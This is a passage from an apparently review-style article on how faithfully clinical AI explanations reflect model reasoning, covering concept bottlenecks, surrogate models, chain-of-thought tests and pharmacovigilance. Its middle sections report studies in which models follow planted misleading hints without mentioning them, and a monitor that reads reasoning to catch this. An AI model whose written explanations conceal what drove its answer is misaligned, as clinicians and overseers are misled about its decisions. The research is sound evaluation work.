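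When a normal coma score appeared to raise the chance of injury, the team corrected this by requiring every weight to have the direction the language model predicted. The AUC stayed at 0.90 and the weights looked more sensible. However, this rule could also remove evidence of a real quirk in the data, such as the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma.

### How extra information leaks through the answers

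The linear step is easy to read, but McInerney and colleagues point out that the way the language model produces the answers remains opaque. A question such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help to predict death, but the doctor would then want to know why the answer was yes.

An answer can also contain more information than its question asks for, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose a note doesn't mention smoking. A person might answer no, but a language model might give a score of 0.05 for most such patients and 0.30 for those with chronic lung disease, because many of them smoke. If lung disease predicts readmission, training can increase the weight on the smoking score because the score partly indicates lung disease. The display would then list smoking as a reason for the prediction, even for a patient who has never smoked.

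Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only its scores for whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct answers were always no and could not help. The scores still helped the model tell odd from even, presumably because some digits look more like a 4 than others do.

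Ragkousis and Parbhoo give a formal definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024):

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the outcome, c are the yes-or-no answers, ĉ are the scores, and H measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the items after the bar are known. Leakage is zero if the scores reduce that uncertainty no more than the yes-or-no answers do.

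By this definition, leakage may explain some of CHiLL's results. Using scores instead of plain answers raised the AUC for death in hospital from 0.719 to 0.806. McInerney and colleagues credit the language model's ability to express uncertainty, which is reasonable because "probably smokes" is more informative than a forced yes. But leaked information would also raise the AUC, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. CHiLL is at less risk of leakage than some designs because it doesn't train Flan-T5 on the outcome. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) warns that leakage is worst when the part that answers the questions and the part that predicts the outcome are trained together.

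Plain yes-or-no answers are safer, but they can also leak extra information. A model might answer yes to the smoking question whenever a note mentions an inhaler. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a check that would catch this. It trains one simple classifier on the correct answers and another on the model's answers, then compares their F1 scores. If the model's answers predict the outcome better than the correct answers do, they must contain extra information. The check needs correct answers supplied by people, which few hospitals have.

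In medical coding, a model that decides from its explanation alone can be much less accurate, so it is tempting to let extra information through. In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) built a strict model that scores each discharge summary for 160 concepts, such as fever, insulin and dialysis, and assigns the 50 most common codes from those scores alone. Its macro-F1, the average F1 over the codes, was 0.164, compared with 0.711 for an opaque attention network called LAAT. The gap is partly due to the strict model's poor calibration at a fixed cut-off, but its AUC was also far lower, at 0.699 against 0.947.

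Sved and Lu's own system, ShifaMind, had a macro-F1 of 0.712, so adding readable concepts does not appear to reduce accuracy. But ShifaMind calculates the concept scores a clinician would inspect separately and does not use them to assign codes, so changing "fever" from 0.9 to 0 would change no code. The codes come from a vector of 768 numbers, which the network builds with 160 attention patterns. Each pattern is initially tied to a named concept, but nothing in training preserves that link. When the researchers replaced the 768-number vector with an ordinary summary of the note, the macro-F1 only fell to 0.689.

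Sved and Lu also masked the words for the five concepts most closely related to a code. The code's probability fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of the note's other codes fell by 0.020. This is good evidence that ShifaMind responds to medically relevant words. An opaque network might well do the same, so the result isn't evidence that the displayed concepts explain the codes. Sved and Lu caution against treating the attention patterns as validated detectors of the named concepts.

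### Training a simple model to imitate a complex one

A hospital that already has an accurate network may prefer to keep it and train a readable model to copy it. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, did this for DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the codes' written descriptions. For each of the 8,922 codes, they trained a linear model to predict the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability from the words in the summary, without using the correct codes. Unlike LIME's linear models, these are trained on real notes and use the same weights for every note.

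A coder sees the snippet with the highest average weight for the code. Wood-Doughty and colleagues used a program trained on the physician's ratings from the CAML study to estimate how convincing these snippets were. It rated 65 of 99 as convincing, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's. The program's ratings matched the physician's only 67% of the time, and once the researchers allowed for the program's uncertainty, the ranges for the two methods overlapped.

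The researchers call the stand-in faithful if its outputs match DR-CAML's on new summaries. The correlation between the two was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. The stand-in was also good at ranking summaries that DR-CAML would assign a code above those it would not (AUC 0.98), but much worse at reproducing the actual assignments (F1 0.42, pooled over all codes). They suggest that a poorly scaled output explains much of the gap.

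"Faithful" here means only that the stand-in's outputs match the network's, even if different words drove them. In the diabetes clinic's notes, "insulin" and the template phrase nearly always appear together. A network could rely on the phrase while its stand-in relied on "insulin", and their outputs would match on almost every note. The stand-in is trained to use few words, so it tends to use only one of the two. A coder would then see "insulin" highlighted and have no reason to suspect the template. Wood-Doughty and colleagues recommend checking that the two models agree on a prediction before using the stand-in to explain it. That check would catch a stand-in whose prediction differs from the network's, but not one that reaches the same prediction from different words.

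Like the linear copy that Kim and colleagues tested, the stand-in also ignores context, so it cannot represent a network that handles negation correctly.

If the stand-in model were used to assign the codes, its explanations would be faithful because its weights would fully explain each decision. But its F1 against the correct codes was 0.326, compared with 0.536 for DR-CAML.

### Should high-stakes models always be interpretable?

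In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones. She reasoned that people cannot know whether to trust a post hoc explanation, or the model it explains, unless they are certain the explanation is faithful. Wood-Doughty and colleagues respond that developers can measure how faithful an explanation is and decide whether it is good enough. But they measure faithfulness by comparing only outputs, which does not answer Rudin's objection.

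The accuracy figures are a better reason to hesitate. AUC and F1 are different scales, so only the two figures within each row can be compared.

| Model and task | Measure | Result | Opaque model | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPatient, diagnoses | AUC | 0.869 | 0.835 | The vectors it compares |
| ClinStructor, death | AUC | 0.869 | 0.882 | The answers and the predictor |
| CHiLL (yes or no), death | AUC | 0.719 | 0.874 | The answers |
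| Strict concept model, 50 codes | Macro-F1 | 0.164 | 0.711 | The concept scores |
| Stand-in used alone, all codes | Pooled F1 | 0.326 | 0.536 | Nothing |

The two designs that lose little or no accuracy also rely most on an opaque network. A hospital that bought ProtoPatient because it is "inherently interpretable" would get an accurate model and a useful pointer to the text, but would still not know why the model treats two patients as similar.

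The table leaves out the simplest alternative, a linear model over the words of the note. In the CHiLL experiments, it was more accurate than BERT at predicting readmission (0.694 against 0.661) and about equal at predicting death (0.872 against 0.874). Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace had found much the same when they compared logistic regression with attention networks. For a single patient, a program can list exactly how much each word added to the score, although nobody can take in all 30,000 weights at once. BERT is now old, and a current language model might do better.

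Rudin's rule is therefore most convincing for risk scores, which doctors cannot check against the chart. A company selling an opaque risk model should at least have to show that the model beats a linear one on the same notes. The rule is much harder to defend in medical coding, where the loss of accuracy is large and coders can check the suggested codes themselves.

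## Can a language model's own written explanation be trusted?

A doctor who asks a language model for its reasons will get a reply in fluent medical English, but nothing in the process that generates the reply checks it against the computation behind the answer. The explanation is more model output, unlike leave-one-out word scores, which can mislead a reader but are measurements of the network. Training favours text that resembles human writing and that people rate highly, and a false account of the model's reasons can meet both criteria.

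An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, can influence the answer, but the model can still draw on the whole question, so the answer may depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

Some researchers use "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that an explanation is true to the input text. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports that between 91% and 96% of ChatGPT's explanations met this standard, including 93% on a collection of posts about adverse drug reactions. This suggests that the explanations rarely invented facts, but an explanation can describe a post accurately and still give the wrong reason for the model's output.

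### Removing the facts that a model cites

If a model says that it relied on a fact, an obvious test is to take the fact away. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six models and 150 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed the explicit mentions of one concept at a time from the question, asked again, and calculated

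score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The score was lower when the original answer was right (0.212) than when it was wrong (0.398). Those two figures imply an overall average of about 0.25, so the 23.3% may come from a slightly different calculation. In the table, "consistency" is the average share of ten runs that gave the same answer to the unaltered question.

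| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Score | Score when right | Score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

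Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. This may be true, but their experiment does not establish it. As with the toy diabetes network, removing one of several redundant clues may not change the answer even if the model used that clue, so an explanation that accurately describes the model's reasoning could score 0. Exam vignettes contain many redundant clues, and the researchers acknowledge that some can remain after the removal.

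The gap between right and wrong answers has a similar explanation. Suppose a model picks the option with the highest total, and each of five cited clues adds 1 point to its choice. On an easy question, nothing favours any other option, so the choice leads by 5 points and still leads by 4 after one clue is removed. On a hard question, other facts give a rival option 4.5 points, so the choice leads by only 0.5 and removing any clue reverses the answer. The model uses all five clues in the same way both times, but it scores 0 on the easy question and 1 on the hard one. Models are right more often on easy questions, and this alone would make scores lower for right answers.

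The study's other results fit this account. MiniMax's score was 0.035 on questions that most of the models got right and 0.382 on the hardest ones. Across the models, the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.47). The researchers read this as a warning that consistent answers may depend on a stable shortcut. But a large lead would also make an answer both consistent and hard to overturn.

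Bolla and colleagues also report no control in which they asked the same question again without removing anything. OpenBioLLM's most common answer came up in 73% of runs, so two runs on the same unaltered question would disagree at least 27% of the time. Its score in the removal test was 0.28. If that test used the same random sampling, removing a concept may have had no more effect than asking twice. For models with more consistent answers, more of the score could reflect a real effect. MedGemma scored 0.23, and its answers would differ by chance at least 4% of the time.

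It is sometimes unclear what the researchers removed. In their worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism among its reasons. The test counts both as causes of the answer, but neither appears in the description of the patient. The model inferred them from the other facts.

The models are also not today's best. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested later models from three of the same developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All ten models in that study each correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. Stronger models probably have larger leads on exam questions too, so they might score even lower in the removal test even if their explanations are no worse.

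Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on more capable models in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026). They gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and required each reasoning step to quote the question exactly. They then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED". The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

Redundancy also affects this result. One question describes a baby with "recurrent bacterial infections", silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The researchers redacted the first phrase but left the next sentence, which described several hospital stays for bacterial infections. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) points out that redacting one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information that remains.

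Afolabi and colleagues also report that redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and they take this as a sign of after-the-fact justification. For ChatGPT-5, the rates were 31% and 5%. But the model had got only eight questions wrong and 92 right, so redaction spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The average accuracy of all three models fell.

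A better test would remove all the cited facts together, including their repetitions, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of uncited facts. It would record changes in the answer's probability as well as in the answer itself, and include repeated runs with nothing removed. Until someone runs such a test, the removal studies support only the narrower conclusion that readers should not assume the answer would have been different without a fact the model names as a reason.

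### Planting a misleading hint

Researchers can avoid the redundancy problem by adding a hint to the input instead of removing information from it. If the model then changes its answer, they know the hint had an effect and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, Claude's accuracy fell from 89% to 20%, ChatGPT's from 91% to 26% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. A subtler cue, three worked examples in which B was always correct, had almost no effect. The models then wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

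A wrong diagnosis in a medical chart can pass from note to note until it looks like established history. Such errors motivated *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, in which Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either contained made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply stated that the option was correct, which nobody would write in a chart. The first two columns of figures show how often each model chose that option. The last two show how often its visible response did not mention the sentence, in a subset of 1,153 questions.

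| Model | Chose it: false evidence | Chose it: assertion | Silent: false evidence | Silent: assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive and was mentioned less often. Leaving it out is not a fault if the model ignored it, but 61% of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the assertion chose the wrong option it named. So roughly half of all GPT-5.4's responses in that condition followed the assertion without saying so. GPT-5.4 was 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option when the assertion came from an authority, but only 4 points more likely when it came from the patient. That may protect against a patient's mistaken belief, but it does little to protect against a colleague's.

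These results are much stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than the removal tests, since the hint changed the answers and the explanations left it out. However, they cover only planted hints. A model's explanations may describe ordinary clinical evidence accurately even if they omit such hints. They may also leave out an influence that nobody thought to plant, such as the patient's race, even if they mention every hint.

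DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b also show the longer reasoning they write before the visible response. This reasoning omitted the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model act as a monitor and try to spot the corrupted answers, with false alarms allowed on 5% of the clean ones. The monitor caught 78% of the corrupted answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but no more than 32% when it read any model's visible response. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. A hospital that buys access to a leading commercial model usually gets only the visible response, because the providers withhold the full reasoning.

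### Altering the written reasoning

A chain of thought could be incomplete and still help determine the answer. Researchers can test whether it affects the answer by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the edited version.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, inserted an irrelevant sentence, or replaced a decisive word. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. Among nine open models, median accuracy was 0.4 points lower when they were asked for reasoning than when they were not.

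They also edited the questions, for example by changing the patient's age or turning "mild" into "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. One edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Two clinicians judged that 98.5% of the edits they reviewed left the original answer defensible, so keeping it was usually reasonable. But the reasoning described a patient or disease that was no longer in the question, which is troubling.

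Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning could still be accurate, just as a student who knows an answer by heart might give a correct proof of it.

However, stable accuracy does not show that the reasoning has no effect. The model can still see the question after its reasoning is edited, so it can repair a damaged argument. Changes from right to wrong answers can also offset changes from wrong to right. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a chain of thought turned 750 of MedGemma's right answers wrong and 512 of its wrong answers right, out of 4,183 exam questions. Accuracy fell by only 5.7 percentage points, but the reasoning had affected at least 30% of the answers. On a question about organophosphate poisoning,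 MedGemma correctly identified the poisoning and the antidote, atropine, but then kept writing and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found more direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its answer. They took 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each chain of thought at several points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer then had to come from the reasoning already written. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the chain when the misleading sentence gave false evidence, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The misleading sentence had therefore influenced the reasoning, even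 though the reasoning never mentioned it.

The two studies are compatible. Xu and colleagues mostly tested small or older models, many of which can answer an exam question without any reasoning, while Linzmayer and Elhadad selected cases in which a reasoning model had gone wrong. How much a chain of thought matters seems to depend on the model and on whether the question requires one. A monitor may learn something from a chain of thought even when it is incomplete, but a doctor cannot treat it as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

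### Can doctors or patients tell?

Afolabi and colleagues also tested their three models on 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians rated the replies for accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and potential harm. Ten laypeople rated how clear, trustworthy and easy to act on the replies were.

The physicians preferred ChatGPT on most measures, while the laypeople liked all three models about equally. The ChatGPT replies that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, greater accuracy was associated with greater trust. The panels were small, and agreement within each was only moderate.

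The physicians' ratings measure the quality of the advice, although the study presents them as a measure of faithfulness. The physicians had no information about what had produced a reply, and the prompt asked for concise advice, not the model's reasons. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, expert judgement of this kind can establish only plausibility. The laypeople gave uniformly good ratings, which suggests that patients would have trouble noticing a poor answer, let alone an unfaithful explanation.

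### Predicting the model from its explanation

The most favourable evidence comes from testing whether a model's explanation helps readers predict its answers in other cases. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be able to guess what it would say about a younger patient. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

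Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a short profile and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that explanations achieve, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10/30, or a third. Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, the gain ranged from 11% for the weakest model to 37% for the best. Among the datasets, it was highest for a diabetes dataset, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

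An explanation might help just because it contains sensible medical reasoning that most models would follow. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop supports their claim that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but another model's explanation still provided most of the gain.

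Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For breast cancer recurrence, this was 1.8 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy, so the models seem to have explained poorly how they used that fact.

This evidence is consistent with the hint experiments, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria fairly well and still leave out an unusual influence on one answer. An average gain of a third is useful to a developer who wants to know how a model generally treats age or blood pressure. But Mayne and colleagues accept that an average does not guarantee that any single explanation is accurate, and a nurse deciding whether to dismiss an alarm needs that assurance. The health profiles in their study are also a sentence or two long and come from tables, so they lack the repetition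 and contradiction of a real chart.

### Does written reasoning help with real clinical notes?

All these tests of faithfulness used exam-style questions, forum posts or short profiles. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues looked for clinical studies that remove reasoning steps to see whether those steps matter. They found only the one by Afolabi and colleagues, and nothing comparable on free-text records that accumulate over time. Their search was not exhaustive, but nobody seems to have measured how faithfully a language model explains the conclusions it draws from a real chart.

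Researchers know more about whether reasoning makes models more accurate on clinical text. In the largest comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the models. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models lost more. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points.

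The losses were greatest when the reasoning was long, and smallest when it kept to medical concepts in the note. Wrong answers tended to come with reasoning full of numbers and abbreviations. Wu and colleagues also had a language model look for errors in the reasoning on three tasks that used MIMIC records. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current.

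Some of the 95 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer without being asked, so for them the comparison shows only the effect of requesting a further explanation. Results for newer models are mixed. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) put 301 questions about health records to Claude Sonnet. Letting it reason at length first raised its accuracy by 2 points overall but didn't help on questions that required combining several facts. On 22 of these harder questions, an ordinary chain of thought got 31.8% right instead of 22.7%, a difference of only two questions. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), which uses questions about discharge summaries, the effect varied by model. Qwen3 did best, at 94.3%, with a prompt that asked for the conclusion before the reasoning.

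Asking a model for reasons may therefore lower its accuracy, so a hospital should compare accuracy on its own notes with and without them. If the reasons do lower accuracy, the hospital could have the model answer first and explain afterwards, but the explanation would then have played no part in producing the answer.

### Quoting the record

A more modest approach is to ask the model to quote the passage that supports each statement. A program can instantly check whether the quoted words appear in the record, and a person can then judge whether they support the claim. Invented quotations also seem to be rare in systems trained to quote evidence, such as Zhang and colleagues' coding model.

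Even an exact quotation does not show what led a model to its answer. In the redaction test by Afolabi and colleagues, every step came with an exact quotation, yet removing the quoted words changed few of the answers. Redundancy in the text may explain much of this, but we can't tell from the quotations alone.

The person checking a quotation also needs to read the text around it, because the quotation may omit a negation or repeat an outdated note. The words "type 2 diabetes" may come from a paragraph about the patient's mother. A model may also quote three findings that support a diagnosis but omit the scan that ruled it out, and the checker would discover this only by reading the whole record.

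Quotations from the chart also leave out the medical rule that connects the facts to the conclusion, and models rarely state it unless asked. Zhao and colleagues gave ten models 365 laboratory reports and scored their replies against physicians' criteria. The models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings, but only 17% for stating the rule that applied and naming a source for it. They earned 37% for applying the rules, so a doctor would often see a conclusion without the guideline needed to check it.

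Summaries raise a further difficulty, because a sentence may combine many parts of the record and have no single passage to quote. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, feed a finished summary to a language model twice, with and without the hospital record, and compare the probability of each word:

support = log(probability with the record) − log(probability without it)

If the record raises the probability of "metoprolol" from 0.02 to 0.60, the support is log 30, or 3.4. If the probability stays at 0.02, the support is 0 and the drug may not be in the record. The researchers combined this measure with hundreds of others from inside the model and trained a classifier on passages that medical experts had marked as unsupported. On summaries of MIMIC records, their best overall classifier had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 for two medical models. False alarms would still be common,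 since only 2% to 7% of the text was unsupported.

The method tests whether the record supports the summary's words, and the model that reads the summary does not have to be the one that wrote it. If a hospital used the same model to write and read the summary, the comparison would also show whether the record as a whole had affected the choice of words. Removing the entire record avoids the problem of redundant clues, but it cannot show which line of the record mattered.

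## What must an explanation show when a model reads drug-safety text?

Drug-safety assessors have to decide whether a particular medicine caused a particular event. To help them, an explanation has to show how the model connected the two, including how it treated dates and other possible causes. Highlighted words rarely show this, and written reasons show it only if they accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

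### From a report to a safety signal

A case safety report begins when a patient, doctor or pharmacist tells a company or regulator about a suspected reaction. Staff check whether the report contains enough information, decide how serious the event was and enter the details in a database. They code the event with MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms, so that "came out in spots" and "skin eruption" can both be recorded as a rash. FAERS, the US database, received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

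Assessors then judge causality, meaning how likely it is that the drug caused the event. Clinicians, regulators and companies all do this, either by clinical judgement alone or with a standard questionnaire (*AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process at the FDA. A reviewer with a safety question retrieves the relevant reports, removes duplicates and assesses the rest one by one. The reviewer then compares the resulting series of cases with the drug's label, its known mechanism and statistics from the whole database.

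The statistics help find signals, which are drug-event pairs that appear together more often than expected. If rash makes up 6% of the reports about one drug and 2% of the reports about all others, the ratio is 3, and someone should investigate. The ratio cannot establish a cause, because many reactions go unreported and the database does not show how many people took the drug. A few detailed reports can be more informative. Assessors attributed a brain infection to natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, after only a few cases, partly because the infection is so rare and the drug could plausibly suppress the immune system.

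Text models can help with most of these steps. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes using them to translate incoming reports, extract data from them, find duplicates and assess causality. The causality assessment depends most on the free-text narrative, which usually contains the timing, the other drugs and the patient's history.

Researchers also look for reactions in clinical notes and patients' posts, and for drug interactions in scientific papers. A typical system finds the names of drugs and symptoms and then classifies how each pair is related. The invented sentence "Clarithromycin raised simvastatin levels, but azithromycin did not" contains three pairs of drugs but describes only one interaction. A highlight on "raised" would fit the correct answer, but it would fit equally well if the system wrongly reported an interaction between azithromycin and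 simvastatin.

### A rash and two drugs

The following invented report is short, but it contains most of what makes the work difficult:

"A 34-year-old woman has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for three years. On 3 May she started amoxicillin for a sore throat. On 9 May her doctor saw an itchy rash on her chest. She had no fever. She stopped amoxicillin on 10 May and continued lisinopril. The rash had gone by 14 May."

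Ball and colleagues list what an assessor looks for in such a report, including the time between drug and event, other drugs and illnesses, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. The table compares these items with what three kinds of output could supply.

| What the assessor needs | In this report | Saliency map | Extracted relation | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
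| Time to onset | Six days for amoxicillin, three years for lisinopril | Highlights on dates, with no calculation | Only if the system also extracts dates | Can state both intervals |
| Effect of stopping | Rash cleared within four days of stopping amoxicillin | Highlights on "stopped" and "gone" | Usually missing | Can state which drug she stopped |
| Effect of restarting | Unknown | Nothing to highlight | Nothing to extract | Can point out the gap, or overlook it |
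| Other causes | The throat infection, or lisinopril | Perhaps "sore throat", with no indication of its role | Can label "sore throat" as the reason for treatment | Can suggest a specific infection |

A saliency map that highlighted "amoxicillin", "rash" and "stopped" would look sensible even if the rash had appeared on 2 May, the day before the patient took her first dose, when amoxicillin could not have caused it. The map also cannot show whether the model treated the sore throat as a side effect or as the reason for the prescription.

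An extracted relation, such as "amoxicillin, adverse reaction, rash", makes the link between drug and event explicit. But this output does not show whether the model used the dates in the text or relied on a learned association between amoxicillin and rashes.

A written rationale can supply everything in the table and also draw on knowledge from outside the report. For example, a sore throat may be a sign of glandular fever, a viral infection that can itself cause a rash and makes one more likely in patients who take amoxicillin. The assessor needs to know whether the model considered this possibility, because it can determine the result.

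The Naranjo scale, a widely used ten-item questionnaire, scores how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. Amoxicillin gets 1 point because rash is a known reaction, 2 because the rash came after the drug, 1 because it cleared when the patient stopped taking the drug, and 1 because a doctor saw it, for a total of 5. The question about other causes subtracts 1 if another cause could explain the rash, adds 2 if the assessor has ruled other causes out, and adds nothing if the answer is unknown. A total of 5 to 8 means "probable" and 1 to 4 means "possible", so the rash is a possible reaction to amoxicillin if glandular fever could explain it, and a probable one otherwise.

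A developer could test a rationale for this report by changing one fact at a time. If the rationale cites the six-day interval, moving the rash to 2 May should sharply lower the score for amoxicillin. If it cites the recovery, having the woman stop lisinopril and continue amoxicillin should also change the result. Unlike deleting words, these edits keep the report readable, and they test the connections between facts. The studies described below report no such test.

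### Highlights for adverse reactions

An explanation can highlight sensible words even when the model is performing the wrong task. In *A computationally efficient biomedical text processing framework for pharmacovigilance*, Rezaei, Safi Samghabadi and colleagues (2025) trained BERT and two related networks on 3,937 tweets about side effects. BERT was 98.6% accurate. SHAP gave the highest scores to drug names such as Lantus (an insulin) and to symptoms such as "blurred vision", which the researchers took as evidence that the networks relied on clinically relevant words.

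However, the labels in their data were cancer, diabetes and high blood pressure, the diseases that the drugs treat. The networks were learning to sort tweets by disease, and the word "Lantus" is almost enough to identify the disease. A linear model that only counted words and word pairs reached 96.1%. The highlights on drug names may well be faithful, but they explain how the networks recognised the disease and do little to help find adverse reactions.

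Rezaei and colleagues also discuss "No ADR with Lantus", which a network wrongly treated as a report of an adverse reaction. They blame the network's poor handling of negation and propose adding a program that detects it. But none of the three labels means "no reaction", so a network trained on them could not give the right answer. They showed SHAP scores for example tweets and compared them between networks, but did not test the scores' faithfulness by removing the highlighted words. Earlier work on attention in adverse-reaction tweets did at least compare the attention weights with other measures.

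*AI-driven pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes LIME as highlighting passages from a patient's medical history, but its example is a hypothetical patient whose predicted risk depends on how similar certain compounds are to known cancer drugs. An assessor could not check that explanation against anything in a case narrative.

CIOMS gives a more useful example, although it is unpublished and includes no figures. A model that sorted incoming reports was missing some serious cases. LIME showed that the model focused on the drug's name, and drug-safety experts noticed that the missed cases involved medicines sold without a prescription. They concluded that the model had learned to treat such medicines as unlikely to cause serious harm. The pattern of missed cases supports this explanation independently of LIME. A direct test would have been to replace the drug names in the missed reports and run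 the model again.

Even a faithful explanation would not show why the patient became ill. *Beyond black boxes* gives the example of a model that predicts adverse reactions mainly from old age and the number of drugs a patient takes. Both may stand in for an unmeasured factor, such as frailty. Assessors may be especially likely to mistake such predictors for causes, because their job is to find causes.

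### Language models that assess causality

Several recent studies have asked language models to complete the Naranjo scale and give reasons. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) tested three small models of up to 8 billion parameters, all trained on medical text, on 150 reports. The best combination of model and prompt put 63.3% of the reports in the same final category as two experts, but its total score matched theirs exactly in only 36 reports. When the same model used a World Health Organization questionnaire instead, agreement fell to 23.3%.

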